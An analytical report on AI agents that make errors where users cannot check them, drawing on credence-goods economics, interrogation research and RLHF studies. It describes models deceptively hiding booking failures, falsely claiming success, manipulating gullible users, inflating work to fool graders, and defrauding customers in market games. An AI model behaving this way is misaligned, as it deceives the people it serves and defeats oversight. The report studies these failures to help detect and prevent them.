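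A direct translator converts the machine's variables into the person's, so if the machine's network places the diamond in the robber's bag, the answer is that the diamond is gone. A human simulator fills in the person's variables using only the footage and the list of actions.

Both methods earn the same score on any question that people can judge, so adding more such questions doesn't help tell them apart. For the same reason, another clean month doesn't change the owner's odds of 8 to 1.

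An obvious remedy, which Christiano and colleagues consider, is to test the reporter on something that the grader knows and an onlooker doesn't. One person operates the vault and tries to fool the others, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the camera's software, and then labels the case with what really happened. An onlooker watching the footage might think of three possible flaws and miss the one the operator used. A reporter that imitates the onlooker would then answer incorrectly, while a direct translator would answer correctly, provided the machine had understood the trick.

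But training could also produce a human simulator that passes this test. Suppose there are a hundred flaws a human operator could have thought of. A reporter that checks for all hundred will find the one the operator used, while still reasoning in human terms from only what is on view. It fails only if the machine missed that flaw, and in that case the direct translator fails too. So the operator's secret gives honest reporters no advantage in training. The difference appears later, when the machine does something that relies on facts no human knows, such as an obscure weakness in its transistors, and only the direct translator reports it.

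The bakery owner's sister-in-law might deliberately pay one supplier twice and ask whether the books show it. A bookkeeper that records whatever looks normal to the owner would miss the double payment. A bookkeeper that checks for everything a relative might try would find it, but could still be careless with the insurance.

Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers change when the machine's understanding of events changes. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same, so it should earn less reward. But the Alignment Research Center found that a reporter can get around this too, by using the machine's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible stories that fit the footage. Its answers then vary without reflecting what the machine understands. Changing a receipt to see whether the entry changes has the same weakness. A bookkeeper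 that makes up plausible amounts may also write a different number the second time, so the owner has to check that the new figure matches the new receipt.

Both counterexamples are worst cases, and only a very capable reporter could work out every secret an operator might have. In the experiments on expertise, models that saw only a single message did little better than guessing. Until agents get much better at this, they will not anticipate everything the owner knows.

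### When hidden knowledge works

Police interviewers often hold evidence that a suspect doesn't know about, and psychologists have tested what happens when interviewers withhold it. Hartwig (2005), in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, reports an experiment with 82 mock suspects. In a staged theft, the guilty suspects took money from a briefcase in a shop. The innocent ones ran an errand in the same shop that required them to touch the briefcase, so evidence such as fingerprints pointed to both groups and interviewers couldn't tell them apart from the case file alone.

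One of 82 police trainees interviewed each suspect, and half of the trainees had taken about three hours of training. The training taught them to find the incriminating facts in the file and plan questions around them. They were to let the suspect give a free account first, then ask about the subject of the evidence without revealing that they had it, and disclose it only at the end. If a witness had seen the suspect's car near the scene, for example, they would ask whether the suspect owned a car, what it looked like, and where it had been that day. The other trainees interviewed however they liked.

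The trained interviewers correctly judged whether the suspect was lying in 35 of 41 cases (85.4%). The untrained ones were right 56.1% of the time, about the same as experienced police officers in another of Hartwig's experiments, who did no better than chance. Training helped with both truth tellers and liars. Trained interviewers believed 85% of the truth tellers and 14% of the liars, while untrained ones believed 57% and 45%.

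The method works because liars and truth tellers respond differently when they don't know what evidence the interviewer has. Truth tellers mostly said their strategy was to describe what had happened. Liars left out more facts connected with the evidence, and those who faced trained interviewers contradicted it more often than those who faced untrained ones.

In an earlier experiment by Hartwig, the only difference was whether interviewers disclosed the evidence at the start or at the end. Students who watched the recordings and judged who was lying were right a little over 60% of the time when the disclosure came late, but only about 42% of the time when it came early. With early disclosure, liars mentioned the evidence as often as truth tellers did and seldom contradicted it, because they knew which facts their story had to fit. *Police officers use of evidence to elicit admissions in a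 fictitious criminal case* describes the same risk that guilty suspects who learn at the start what evidence the investigator holds can build a story around it.

These liars were tailoring their accounts, which they could do only after somebody told them what the interviewer knew. For the owner, the withheld evidence is the few entries that she knows about and the agent thinks she doesn't. In the example above, there were three of these among the 150 entries that the agent thought were safe. The agent expected her to know the other 37 entries she remembers, so they are like fingerprints that the interviewer mentioned at the start.

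Suppose she finds an error in one of those three places and the other 37 entries are all correct. This would happen about 15% of the time with the tailoring agent that has to guess, just under 3% of the time with a careless agent, and a little over 2% of the time with an honest agent that makes two random slips a month. If she started out thinking the agent was 80% likely to be honest, 10% careless and 10% tailoring, she should now put tailoring at about 41% and honesty at 52%. She learns more from that one error than from years of correct flour entries, but it doesn't prove that the agent is tailoring its errors.

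An interviewer can draw firmer conclusions than a user checking an agent. An innocent suspect knows whether he touched a briefcase that morning, so a false denial needs explaining, whereas an honest agent may simply have misread an invoice. Even so, trained interviewers disbelieved about one truth teller in seven. The crimes were also staged, the suspects had little to lose, and each group had only 41 interviews, so the 85% shouldn't be taken as what police would achieve in real cases.

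### What each question gives away

With three surprises among the 150 entries, the owner has about a 15% chance of catching at least one of the agent's eight errors. If she asks about one of the surprises before the agent has finished the March books, the agent can start taking care over that entry too, and her chance drops to about 10%. Asking about a second lowers it to about 5%. Once the agent knows about all three, her chance is zero, and she again learns nothing about tailoring from a clean month.

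The order that Hartwig's trainees followed would suit her fairly well. The finished ledger is a free account, because the agent committed to its 200 claims before hearing anything from her. She can then ask what arrived on the 14th and who signed for it, without mentioning that she was in the shop and counted the sacks.

Asking about several other days would help to hide which one matters, but she wouldn't know whether the agent's answers about those days were right. She could even pick the days at random, but then she would have to look up the answers instead of relying on her memory.

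The owner faces a harder choice when she finds an error, because asking for a correction reveals what she can check. The interviewers in these experiments questioned each suspect only once, so they lost nothing by showing their evidence at the end. But the owner still needs a bookkeeper in April, and an agent that remembers the correction may start taking care with every delivery that arrives on her days off.

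She might also gain from this because an agent that has just been surprised may suspect that she knows more than she does. *Interviewing strategically to elicit admissions from guilty suspects* (2015) tested a tactic based on that idea with 90 participants. The interviewer confronts suspects with contradictions between their story and the evidence, to make them overestimate how much other evidence the interviewer has and become more forthcoming.

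The bakery owner's actual knowledge determines how often she catches errors, but a calculating agent decides how many errors to risk based on what it thinks she knows. If her correction made it believe that she could check one in ten of its "safe" entries, rather than one in fifty, it would estimate its chance of getting eight errors past her in a month at 43% instead of 85%. An agent that wanted to keep her trust might then take care over many more entries than she could actually check. Her correction wouldn't have this effect on an agent whose carelessness is a habit left by training, because that agent isn't weighing the risk of being caught.

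## How do experts treat customers who cannot check their work?

Most of what a bookkeeper does for the bakery owner is a credence good, a service where the customer cannot tell, even after receiving it, whether it was good or necessary. Darby and Karni coined the term in 1973. Car repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city are the usual examples. Economists have studied such markets for decades, so there is far more evidence about how mechanics and taxi drivers treat uninformed customers than about how AI agents treat them.

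### Three kinds of fraud

*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) describes three kinds of fraud, drawing on a 2006 survey of the field by Dulleck and Kerschbamer. In overtreatment, the seller provides more than the customer needs, like a mechanic who replaces sound brakes. In undertreatment, the seller provides too little to solve the problem. In overcharging, the seller bills for more than the customer got.

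A bookkeeping agent that charges by usage could overtreat the owner by going through the flour deliveries three times. It could undertreat her by entering the whole insurance premium in March without working out the monthly share, or overcharge her by billing for matching receipts it never opened.

It is hard to prove any of this from the results alone. A mechanic may replace a part early out of caution, or replace the wrong part out of incompetence. Balafoutas and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Surgeons may operate too readily on people who can't question them, but doctors and their families may also want less surgery.

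### What verifiability and liability change

Economists often study these markets with a game that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter used in a 2011 experiment. Each customer has a small or a big problem, with equal probability, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer and an unsolved one nothing. Four experts post whole-number prices for the two treatments and compete for four customers, each of whom can stay away and receive 1.6 instead.

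Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, shows that if customers in this game can't tell which treatment they got, a selfish expert should always give the cheap one and charge for the expensive one. The cheap treatment solves the problem half the time, so a visit is worth 5 − p to the customer, where p is the price of the expensive treatment. She will come only if p is 3 or less. Competition brings the price down to 3, which leaves her with 2 on average and the expert with 1. Honest treatment would always solve the problem at an average cost of 4, for a joint gain of 6 instead of 3.

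Under verifiability, the customer can see which treatment she received, but not whether it was the right one. The expert can no longer bill for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one, but still prefers whichever has the larger margin. If the prices are 3 and 7, both treatments have a margin of 1, so the expert has no reason to choose the wrong one. A customer who understands this will look for equal margins, which restores the full gain of 6.

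Under liability, the expert has to solve the problem, so undertreatment disappears. He can still charge the higher price for a cheap treatment, but customers expect that, and competition lowers the price to 5. The joint gain is again 6, because overcharging in this game only moves money from the customer to the expert and doesn't waste it as undertreatment does.

For the bakery owner, verifiability could mean a reliable log of the files the agent opened. She would know that it had read the insurance contract, but not whether it had spread the premium correctly. Liability could mean that someone else pays for wrong entries, but only if someone finds the errors. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) points out that an expert's fraud or negligence is often impossible to prove.

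### Taxi rides in Athens

Unlike the customers in this game, real customers differ in how much they know, and a taxi driver can often tell from a sentence or two. In July 2010, Balafoutas and colleagues sent three men in their late twenties to the same taxi stand, a minute or two apart, to travel to the same destination. One only named the destination, in Greek. Another also spoke Greek, but asked whether the driver knew the address and explained that he wasn't familiar with the city. The third gave the same explanation in English. The men switched roles between trips and carried hidden GPS loggers so that the researchers could work out the correct fare.

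These roles separate knowledge of the streets of Athens from knowledge of how taxis charge. Greece has a single national taxi tariff, so a Greek from elsewhere probably knows how taxis charge but may not know the streets. A foreigner probably knows neither.

The drivers' cheating followed the same division. In 174 rides, drivers took passengers who said they didn't know the city about 10% further than the shortest route, whichever language the passengers spoke, compared with 5% for apparent locals. They overcharged foreigners on 19% of rides, Greeks from out of town on 9% and locals on 5%. Most drivers who overcharged invented surcharges or used the night tariff during the day. The average overcharge was €4.30, and the average fare was about €12.

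*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) found that passengers who did not know the tariff were about fifteen percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. An earlier version of the study, with half as many rides, had found an effect of knowledge too, and had also found that drivers took men in suits on longer detours than men in casual clothes. The published version, which covered 348 rides (Balafoutas, 2013, *Don't get taken for a ride*), found no effect of perceived income on fraud.

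The results suggest that drivers chose the kind of fraud each passenger was least likely to notice, which is tailoring in this report's sense. If drivers had cheated foreigners because foreigners seldom complain to the authorities or use the same taxi again, foreigners should also have had longer detours than visiting Greeks, and they didn't.

Ignorance doesn't explain the pattern either, though it might explain a similar pattern in an AI bookkeeper's errors. The researchers chose places that were easy to find, and the longer routes did not save time. But a driver can claim that he took a detour to avoid traffic, and he has no such excuse for an invented surcharge. Detours of at least 5% occurred on 45% of rides, while only 11% involved overcharging. Many bookkeeping errors resemble the detours, because they could be honest mistakes.

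Even so, most drivers were honest, and about four in five foreigners paid the correct fare for the distance. Guessing what a stranger knows can also make people more helpful. In a 1968 experiment that Balafoutas and colleagues describe, a man asked pedestrians in Boston for directions in either the local dialect or one from rural Missouri. They gave him longer and more detailed directions when he sounded like an outsider.

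### Repair quotes, tax returns and alibis

In *Repairing the Damage*, Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer (2017) had callers phone car-repair shops and ask for a price. The callers appeared to be correctly informed, misinformed or uninformed about the usual price. Shops quoted more to callers who mentioned a higher expected price. When callers seemed not to know the usual price, women got higher quotes than men, but the difference disappeared when callers mentioned an expected price.

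The shops adjusted their price to what the caller seemed likely to accept. A high quote isn't fraud, and the caller can ring another garage, but raising the quote for a caller who overestimates the price resembles sycophancy. The difference between men and women suggests that sellers who don't know what a customer knows may rely on a stereotype. An AI agent could do the same, since chatbots form internal estimates of a user's sex and education.

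Balafoutas advises customers to seem informed, for instance by mentioning a made-up doctor in the family or learning a few technical terms. He also suggests asking the mechanic to put the old parts in the boot. The technical terms work only while the mechanic believes the customer understands them, but the old parts are evidence the customer can show to someone else.

Tax returns are closer to the bakery's books, because a single document contains some claims the tax authority can easily check and others it can't. In 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom they randomly selected for thorough audits. Evasion was close to zero on income that employers, banks and others reported directly to the tax authority, but substantial on income that only the taxpayers reported. Earlier audits and letters threatening an audit increased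 self-reported income but had no effect on the income that others reported.

Danish taxpayers generally know which figures the tax authority already has, just as the agent knows which 40 entries the owner remembers. An authority that checked only wages would conclude that Danes hardly ever evade tax. Some of the unreported income may be due to honest mistakes, though, because a small business's profit is harder to calculate than a salary.

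Liars may use a similar strategy when they account for their movements. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher proposed in 2014 that liars try to sound forthcoming while avoiding details that an investigator could check. Phone records can confirm that a suspect rang his sister at noon, for example, but not that he sat on a bench thinking about work. In their experiment, liars gave fewer checkable details than truth tellers. Later meta-analyses found the same tendency on average, but the difference was moderate and varied between studies, so counting checkable details is a weak test of whether a particular person is lying. The difference seems to be larger when interviewers warn people that they will check.

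The owner could look for something similar in her books. She can check an entry that lists a supplier, a date and an invoice number, but not one that reads "sundries, $85". If many of the 160 entries are that vague, she has a reason to ask for receipts. But a language model can easily invent an invoice number, so the number is weak evidence unless somebody looks it up.

### Language models in the same market

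Erlei's experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, as the expert. In three versions of the prompt, the model's objective was to maximise its own payoff, to care only about fairness between itself and the customer, or to maximise their total payoff. A fourth version gave no objective.

In the first simulations, the customers were also copies of Claude. All of them approached an expert when experts were liable, and none did otherwise. Even when no customers came, the experts had to state how they would treat each one, so Erlei could see how honest they would have been. With no rules in place, the selfish version would always undertreat customers with big problems and overcharge everyone. The version without an objective also strongly tended to defraud customers, while the other two were mostly honest.

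Under liability, however, the version that maximised the total payoff overcharged customers 92% of the time. This was consistent with its instructions, because overcharging leaves the total unchanged. The version with a fairness objective charged the honest price 98% of the time.

Erlei then recruited people as customers and told the selfish version of Claude that its choices affected their real earnings. Without verifiability or liability, between 44% and 50% of customers approached a Claude expert, compared with 66% for human experts in a separate experiment. In the basic version, a group of four customers earned 3.58 in total from a market with Claude experts, less than the 6.4 they would have received by staying out. With human experts, a group earned 7.4.

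The markets with Claude experts produced 37% of the maximum possible income without rules, 39% with verifiability and 84% with liability. The markets with human experts produced 61%, 65% and 84% in the same three conditions.

In another version, Claude also received 300 records of the prices human experts had set and which expert each customer had chosen. Under verifiability, it then charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which left a margin of 2 on both. In theory, customers should look for equal margins like these, and 67% of them approached an expert, about the same share as for human experts. But Claude still gave every customer the cheap treatment, though it gained nothing from this. The records showed which prices attracted customers but not which treatments the human experts had given. Customers had correct-looking prices to judge by, much as the owner had 40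 correct entries.

Erlei and Meub had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, play both experts and customers for 16 rounds. In some markets, customers could recognise an expert who had treated them before. The table shows how often experts chose to undertreat customers with big problems, alongside the human results from the 2011 experiment by Dulleck and colleagues.

| Expert | No verifiability | Recognisable experts | Verifiability | Both |
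|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Human experts cheated less when customers could see which treatment they got or recognise the expert. Those conditions made little difference to GPT-5.1 when it had a selfish objective or none. The simulated customers mostly looked for low prices and ignored margins, so experts didn't lose business by cheating. In single-round markets, every customer entered when experts were liable, because liability ruled out undertreatment. Experts without instructions to consider the other player still overcharged when they could.

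Erlei and Meub also measured efficiency, the gain a market achieved over staying away, as a share of the largest possible gain. Human markets reached 13% without verifiability and 34% with it. With GPT-5.1 experts whose objective was fairness or the total payoff, efficiency was between 75% and 95%. Where experts could not be recognised, verifiability seemed to lower efficiency, from 50% to 20% with selfish experts and from 47% to 9% with experts that had no objective.

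But the experts' behaviour can't explain those falls. Nearly all experts undertreated customers with or without verifiability, and more customers took part when they had verifiability. If half the problems are big and every expert gives the cheap treatment, efficiency can't exceed 32%, because prices only move money between the players. The markets that reached 47% and 50% must have had an unusually large share of small problems. The fraud rates therefore show the effect of verifiability better than the efficiency figures do.

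Whether these models cheat more than people depends on which people we compare them with. In the 2011 experiment, human experts overcharged 79% of the time when customers could not verify the work and the experts had no reputation to protect. In Erlei's online experiment, only 15% to 20% of human experts overcharged.

Cheating is unsurprising when a model is instructed to care only about its own payoff. The results from prompts that gave no objective are more interesting, but those prompts weren't neutral either. They instructed the model to find a strategy for a game and, except under liability, included a statement that it had no legal obligation to solve the other player's problem. They also labelled the two sides "Player A" and "Player B", so nothing suggested a professional's duties to a client. A model instructed to keep accurate books may behave differently.

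Neither study varied how much individual customers seemed to know. The studies show what these models did when no customer could judge the service, but not whether a model would cheat different customers in different ways, as the Athens drivers did.

### Where an agent's incentives come from

A taxi driver who overcharges keeps the extra fare, and that incentive stays the same from day to day. A bookkeeping agent gains nothing obvious from a wrong insurance figure. Any incentive it has to cut corners comes from its training or instructions. In Erlei and Meub's markets, changing the objective in the prompt reduced undertreatment from nearly every case to almost none, and no regulator could change a driver's motives that easily. But a provider could also change an agent's instructions overnight, so its past honesty would be a poor guide to its future behavior.

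The company that provides the agent does have ordinary financial interests. Erlei let human experts hand their decisions to Claude, and in some markets the experts could choose its objective. When they could, and the market had no other rules, 11% of customers went to a selfish Claude if the objective was visible, compared with 53% if it was hidden. Markets with visible objectives reached 74% of the maximum income, and markets with hidden objectives reached 52%. But experts earned most when the only Claude on offer was selfish and customers weren't told, so a company might profit from keeping an agent's instructions secret.

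Training can also make an agent less honest without anyone instructing it to lie. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models haggle over groceries such as rice and cooking oil. Sometimes one side knew both the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay, while the other knew only its own limit. The better-informed side often misled the other, scoring between 1.0 and 1.3 on an honesty scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant withholding information without lying. Yet it got only 28% to 42% of the gain from the deal. Further training to maximise profit got the agents better deals and made them more dishonest.

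These scores show that a model can mislead without profiting from it, and that rewarding profit can make this worse. But people also bluff when they haggle, so the same models wouldn't necessarily falsify a client's books.

The results on liability are also hard to apply to the owner's case. In the experiments, liability was a rule of the game that made undertreatment impossible. A real contract can only require someone to pay for an error after it is found. A driver may worry about a fine or losing his licence, but a model has no money or licence to lose, so liability would have to work through the company that trains or instructs the agent.

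## Can training produce this behaviour without any plan to deceive?

A bookkeeping agent gains nothing from a wrong insurance figure, but its training may have rewarded skipping the work behind such figures. Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers adjust the first model to produce more answers that the second one scores highly. The reward therefore depends on what looked right to the people who judged the answers.

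Suppose that checking an entry against its receipt cuts the chance of an error from 10% to 2%. The agent loses one point for each error the grader notices and 0.01 points for each check, perhaps because the developers penalise long and expensive work. If the grader notices an error with probability q, checking saves 0.08 × q points on average, so it raises the agent's expected score only when q is above 0.125. For a flour delivery with a q of 0.95, checking saves 0.076 points, well over the 0.01-point penalty. For an insurance entry with a q of 0.01, it saves 0.0008 points, less than a tenth of the penalty.

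I made these numbers up, but the calculation doesn't assume that the agent knows about the grader or wants anything from her. Training strengthens whatever scored well. If checking took no effort, the agent would lose nothing by taking care over the insurance, but it would gain almost nothing either. The agent might also apply the care it learned on the flour to the insurance, which is roughly what Cotra's optimists expect.

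A habit that arises this way fits what the graders could check. What they could check is most similar to what the bakery owner can check when the graders are users like her.

### When the grader sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF rewards under partial observability, where the evaluator sees only part of what the agent did. In the paper's model, the agent knows the full state of its environment, while the human sees only some of it, such as a log file. The human uses what she sees to form a belief about what happened, and she prefers whichever piece of work has the higher expected value under that belief.

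Let G be the true value of what the agent did, and G_obs the human's estimate of that value. J and J_obs are the averages of G and G_obs over everything that might happen when the agent follows a given policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. Standard RLHF assumes that the human sees everything. Given enough comparisons, it therefore produces a policy that maximises J_obs, although the human wants a high J.

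She can overestimate or underestimate the work. The overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the average of each error under the agent's policy with its average under a truly optimal one.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if both E⁺ and J_obs are higher than under the optimal policy, meaning that the agent looks better and the human overrates it by more. A policy shows overjustification if both E⁻ and J are lower than under the optimal policy, meaning that the human underrates the agent by less but the agent does the task less well. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how hard she worked, which leaves no time to discuss what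 to do next.

Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Take a policy that maximises J_obs but not J, and compare it with one that maximises J but not J_obs. The first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. G_obs minus G always equals E⁺ minus E⁻, so on average

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

If the first policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, it must have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻.

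In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. It can stop after the driver, try CUDA and log any error, or try CUDA with a command that suppresses error messages. The driver alone is worth 1 to the user and both together are worth 11. A failed CUDA installation brings the total down to −4, or to −5 if the agent hides the failure, since the user would rather know. (The size of that last penalty is adjustable, and 1 fits the values in their experiments.)

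If the log shows nothing after the driver, the user can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely, and CUDA installs correctly half the time.

| What the agent does | True value | Value in the user's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

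The best policy is to log errors, but RLHF would train the agent to hide them. This is called deceptive inflation, and the average overestimate is 1.5.

A more suspicious user would prevent this. Once she puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six, hiding errors scores worse than logging them. But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA works only 10% of the time and she is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The agent should then stop after the driver, which is worth 1, but she would suspect a cover-up and value it at −4.4. Trying CUDA and leaving any errors visible is worth −2.5 on average, and her estimate matches. RLHF would therefore teach the agent to try CUDA, which is an example of overjustification.

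In the bakery example, deceptive inflation might mean that the bookkeeper reports an insurance figure that looks finished but has no calculation behind it. Overjustification might mean that it attaches three documents to every flour delivery and never does the insurance. The bookkeeper can inflate its work without suppressing an error message, because the owner already can't see whether it read the contract.

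The theorem doesn't establish how large the harm will be, and real graders are less consistent than the human in the model. Seeing only part of the agent's work is also not enough to cause the problem. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly which policy the agent follows, even if she sees none of its work, because she can allow for what she can't see. But a grader would have to know that policy in advance, and training keeps changing it.

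### Sycophancy, reward hacking and tailoring

An agent trained this way could get the insurance wrong for several reasons. Say the annual premium is $3,000, so March's share is $250. The owner has said she thinks the insurance costs about $300 a month, but she is guessing and will never look it up. The developers trained the agent on a test that compared each month's books with the bank statement, and the whole premium left the account in March.

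A sycophantic agent writes $300, because that is what the user believes. A reward-hacking agent enters the full $3,000 in March to make the books match the bank statement, and she would object to that at once. A tailoring agent copies last year's share of $230 without opening the contract, because she can't tell a right figure from a wrong one. That figure contradicts her belief and doesn't make the books match the bank statement, so neither sycophancy nor reward hacking explains it.

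Sycophancy follows what the user believes, reward hacking follows the measure, and tailoring follows what the user can check, but a single false statement can fit all three. For example, an assistant might try to book a flight, get an error that the user can't see, and report that the booking went through. That report is what the user wanted to hear, it earns the reward without the work if the developers train on thumbs-up ratings, and it concerns the one step the user couldn't check. Observers couldn't tell from that conversation which of the three they were looking at, and there may be no difference to find during training, since the same thumbs-up strengthens all three.

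### A booking assistant trained on thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built such an assistant for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta that had already had safety training. The assistant talked to simulated users, whose ratings came from other language models. The researchers trained it towards its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

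In the booking setting, users asked for flights, hotel rooms, restaurant tables or event tickets. The booking tool always returned an error that users couldn't see, and they tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned it. During training, the assistant mostly stopped mentioning the error. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded, or raised doubts about the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It also learned to act as if it had never tried to book, and to ask for more details.

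Nobody told the model to lie, and the original version almost always behaved well in this setting. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training. But the setup did not reward honesty. The error message included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error, which seems to rule out the most natural honest reply, an offer to try again. The ratings also came during the conversation, long before a real traveller would have reached the airport and discovered the problem.

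The other three settings were therapy-style conversations, advice about risky choices, and political questions. In the therapy setting, simulated users described problems such as smoking, gambling or violent urges, and at first they all rated the model highly when it encouraged the behaviour. The researchers admit that this is unrealistic, so they also trained models on a mixed population. Most of these users had profiles suggesting they were independent, and they rated sensible advice highly. A minority had profiles suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they still rewarded encouragement.

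Even when only 2% of users belonged to that minority, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one test, it treated two people differently when their profiles were almost identical except for character traits. The result also held when the model had cues other than an explicit description of someone as gullible.

These users were easier to influence, but not necessarily less able to check. A smoker whose chatbot encourages him to keep smoking can look up the risks as easily as anyone else. In the booking setting, none of the users could check, so the assistant had nobody to single out.

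The experiments show the two parts of tailoring separately. Training taught a model to make false claims about something users couldn't see, and it taught a model to behave differently with a small group it recognised from their profiles. A developer who trained on ratings from real bakery owners might get both at once, because only owners who knew no accounting would give good ratings to wrong insurance figures. This seems likely to me, but the experiments didn't test it.

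Williams and colleagues had one of the therapy models write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done in training. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Quite often, it showed a willingness to manipulate people for their own supposed benefit, and in rare cases it gave openly harmful motives. The researchers suggest that this reasoning could be a rationalisation of whatever training had rewarded, rather than a plan to deceive. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, so we can't tell from these texts whether the model had such a plan.

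#### Why standard tests and fixes did so little

Williams and colleagues found that the harmful models did about as well as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Often there was no difference, even when every user in training had given exploitable ratings. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting had done so, there was none at all. Benchmark questions contain few of the cues that triggered the behaviour. An accountant who tested the bakery's agent with her own questions could also miss the harmful behaviour, if the agent behaves well with people who sound like accountants.

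The researchers then tried to repair the training, first by mixing in conversations from two standard safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the benchmark scores. A developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the repair had worked.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that trained the assistant against the vetoed conversations instead of discarding them. Vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the vetoes stopped the assistant from learning to claim false successes, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, which GPT-4o-mini had more trouble recognising as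 harmful.

All of these results come from simulated users and small models. Similar behaviour appeared when the researchers trained several of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but today's leading models are far more capable. The experiments don't show whether a more capable model would find exploitable users more easily or whether its safety training would hold up better.

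### Real people with a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, from the APPS set of programming problems, it wrote a short program. The evaluators then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, or ten minutes for a program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the work came from before or after RLHF.

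RLHF barely improved correctness, but people approved the work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY and from 29.6% to 47.9% on APPS. The paper's summary gives these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but those figures are percentage points, and the relative increase was about 60% on both.

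On QuALITY, evaluators were wrong 42.9% of the time before the model was trained with RLHF and 58.5% of the time afterwards. Random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. Most individual evaluators got worse, so a few careless ones can't explain the result. Evaluators who judged code also spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

The programming experiment is the closest parallel to the bakery. In a pilot study, people had tested programs on about two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. After training, even the model's wrong programs tended to pass every test the evaluators wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first one. In one comparison, the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the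 original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so people depended more on their tests.

A model rewarded for passing two easy tests will learn to pass easy tests, so part of this result follows from the design. But the evaluators wrote new tests that the model had never seen, and those also failed to catch its errors. The reading task gave similar results with a much less artificial reward. The researchers trained a reward model on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models, and the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often and its answers improved.

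The reward favoured work that looked right, which is enough to explain all of this without a plan to deceive. One result hints that such habits may also differ internally from deception that researchers build in on purpose. An earlier method could detect flawed programs almost perfectly in a model trained to write them in response to a trigger. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their RLHF model, and it did little better than guessing. But a detector can fail for many reasons, so this doesn't show that the model had no plan to deceive.

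This model had adapted to what people generally check. It had no information about the person who would judge its work, so it couldn't have been more careful for some people than for others. The judges had three minutes to read a long passage, and would presumably have caught more errors with more time.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence. Its experiment trained small Llama models to advise shoppers on products whose features only the assistant could see. A larger model played the shoppers and rated each conversation as soon as it ended. During training, the ratings rose while the real value of the purchases fell, until the average shopper would have been better off buying nothing. One trained model assured a shopper who needed an 8K television that two of the three on offer had that resolution, when none did.

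### Rewarding something other than appearances

Liang and colleagues propose that evaluators rate advice after learning how things turned out. Letting real people suffer the consequences of bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical, so a language model simulates what the shopper would buy and whether the product would meet her needs, and the evaluator sees the result. The assistant can still influence what the shopper buys, but not how good the product turns out to be, so a false promise about the television no longer earns a better rating.

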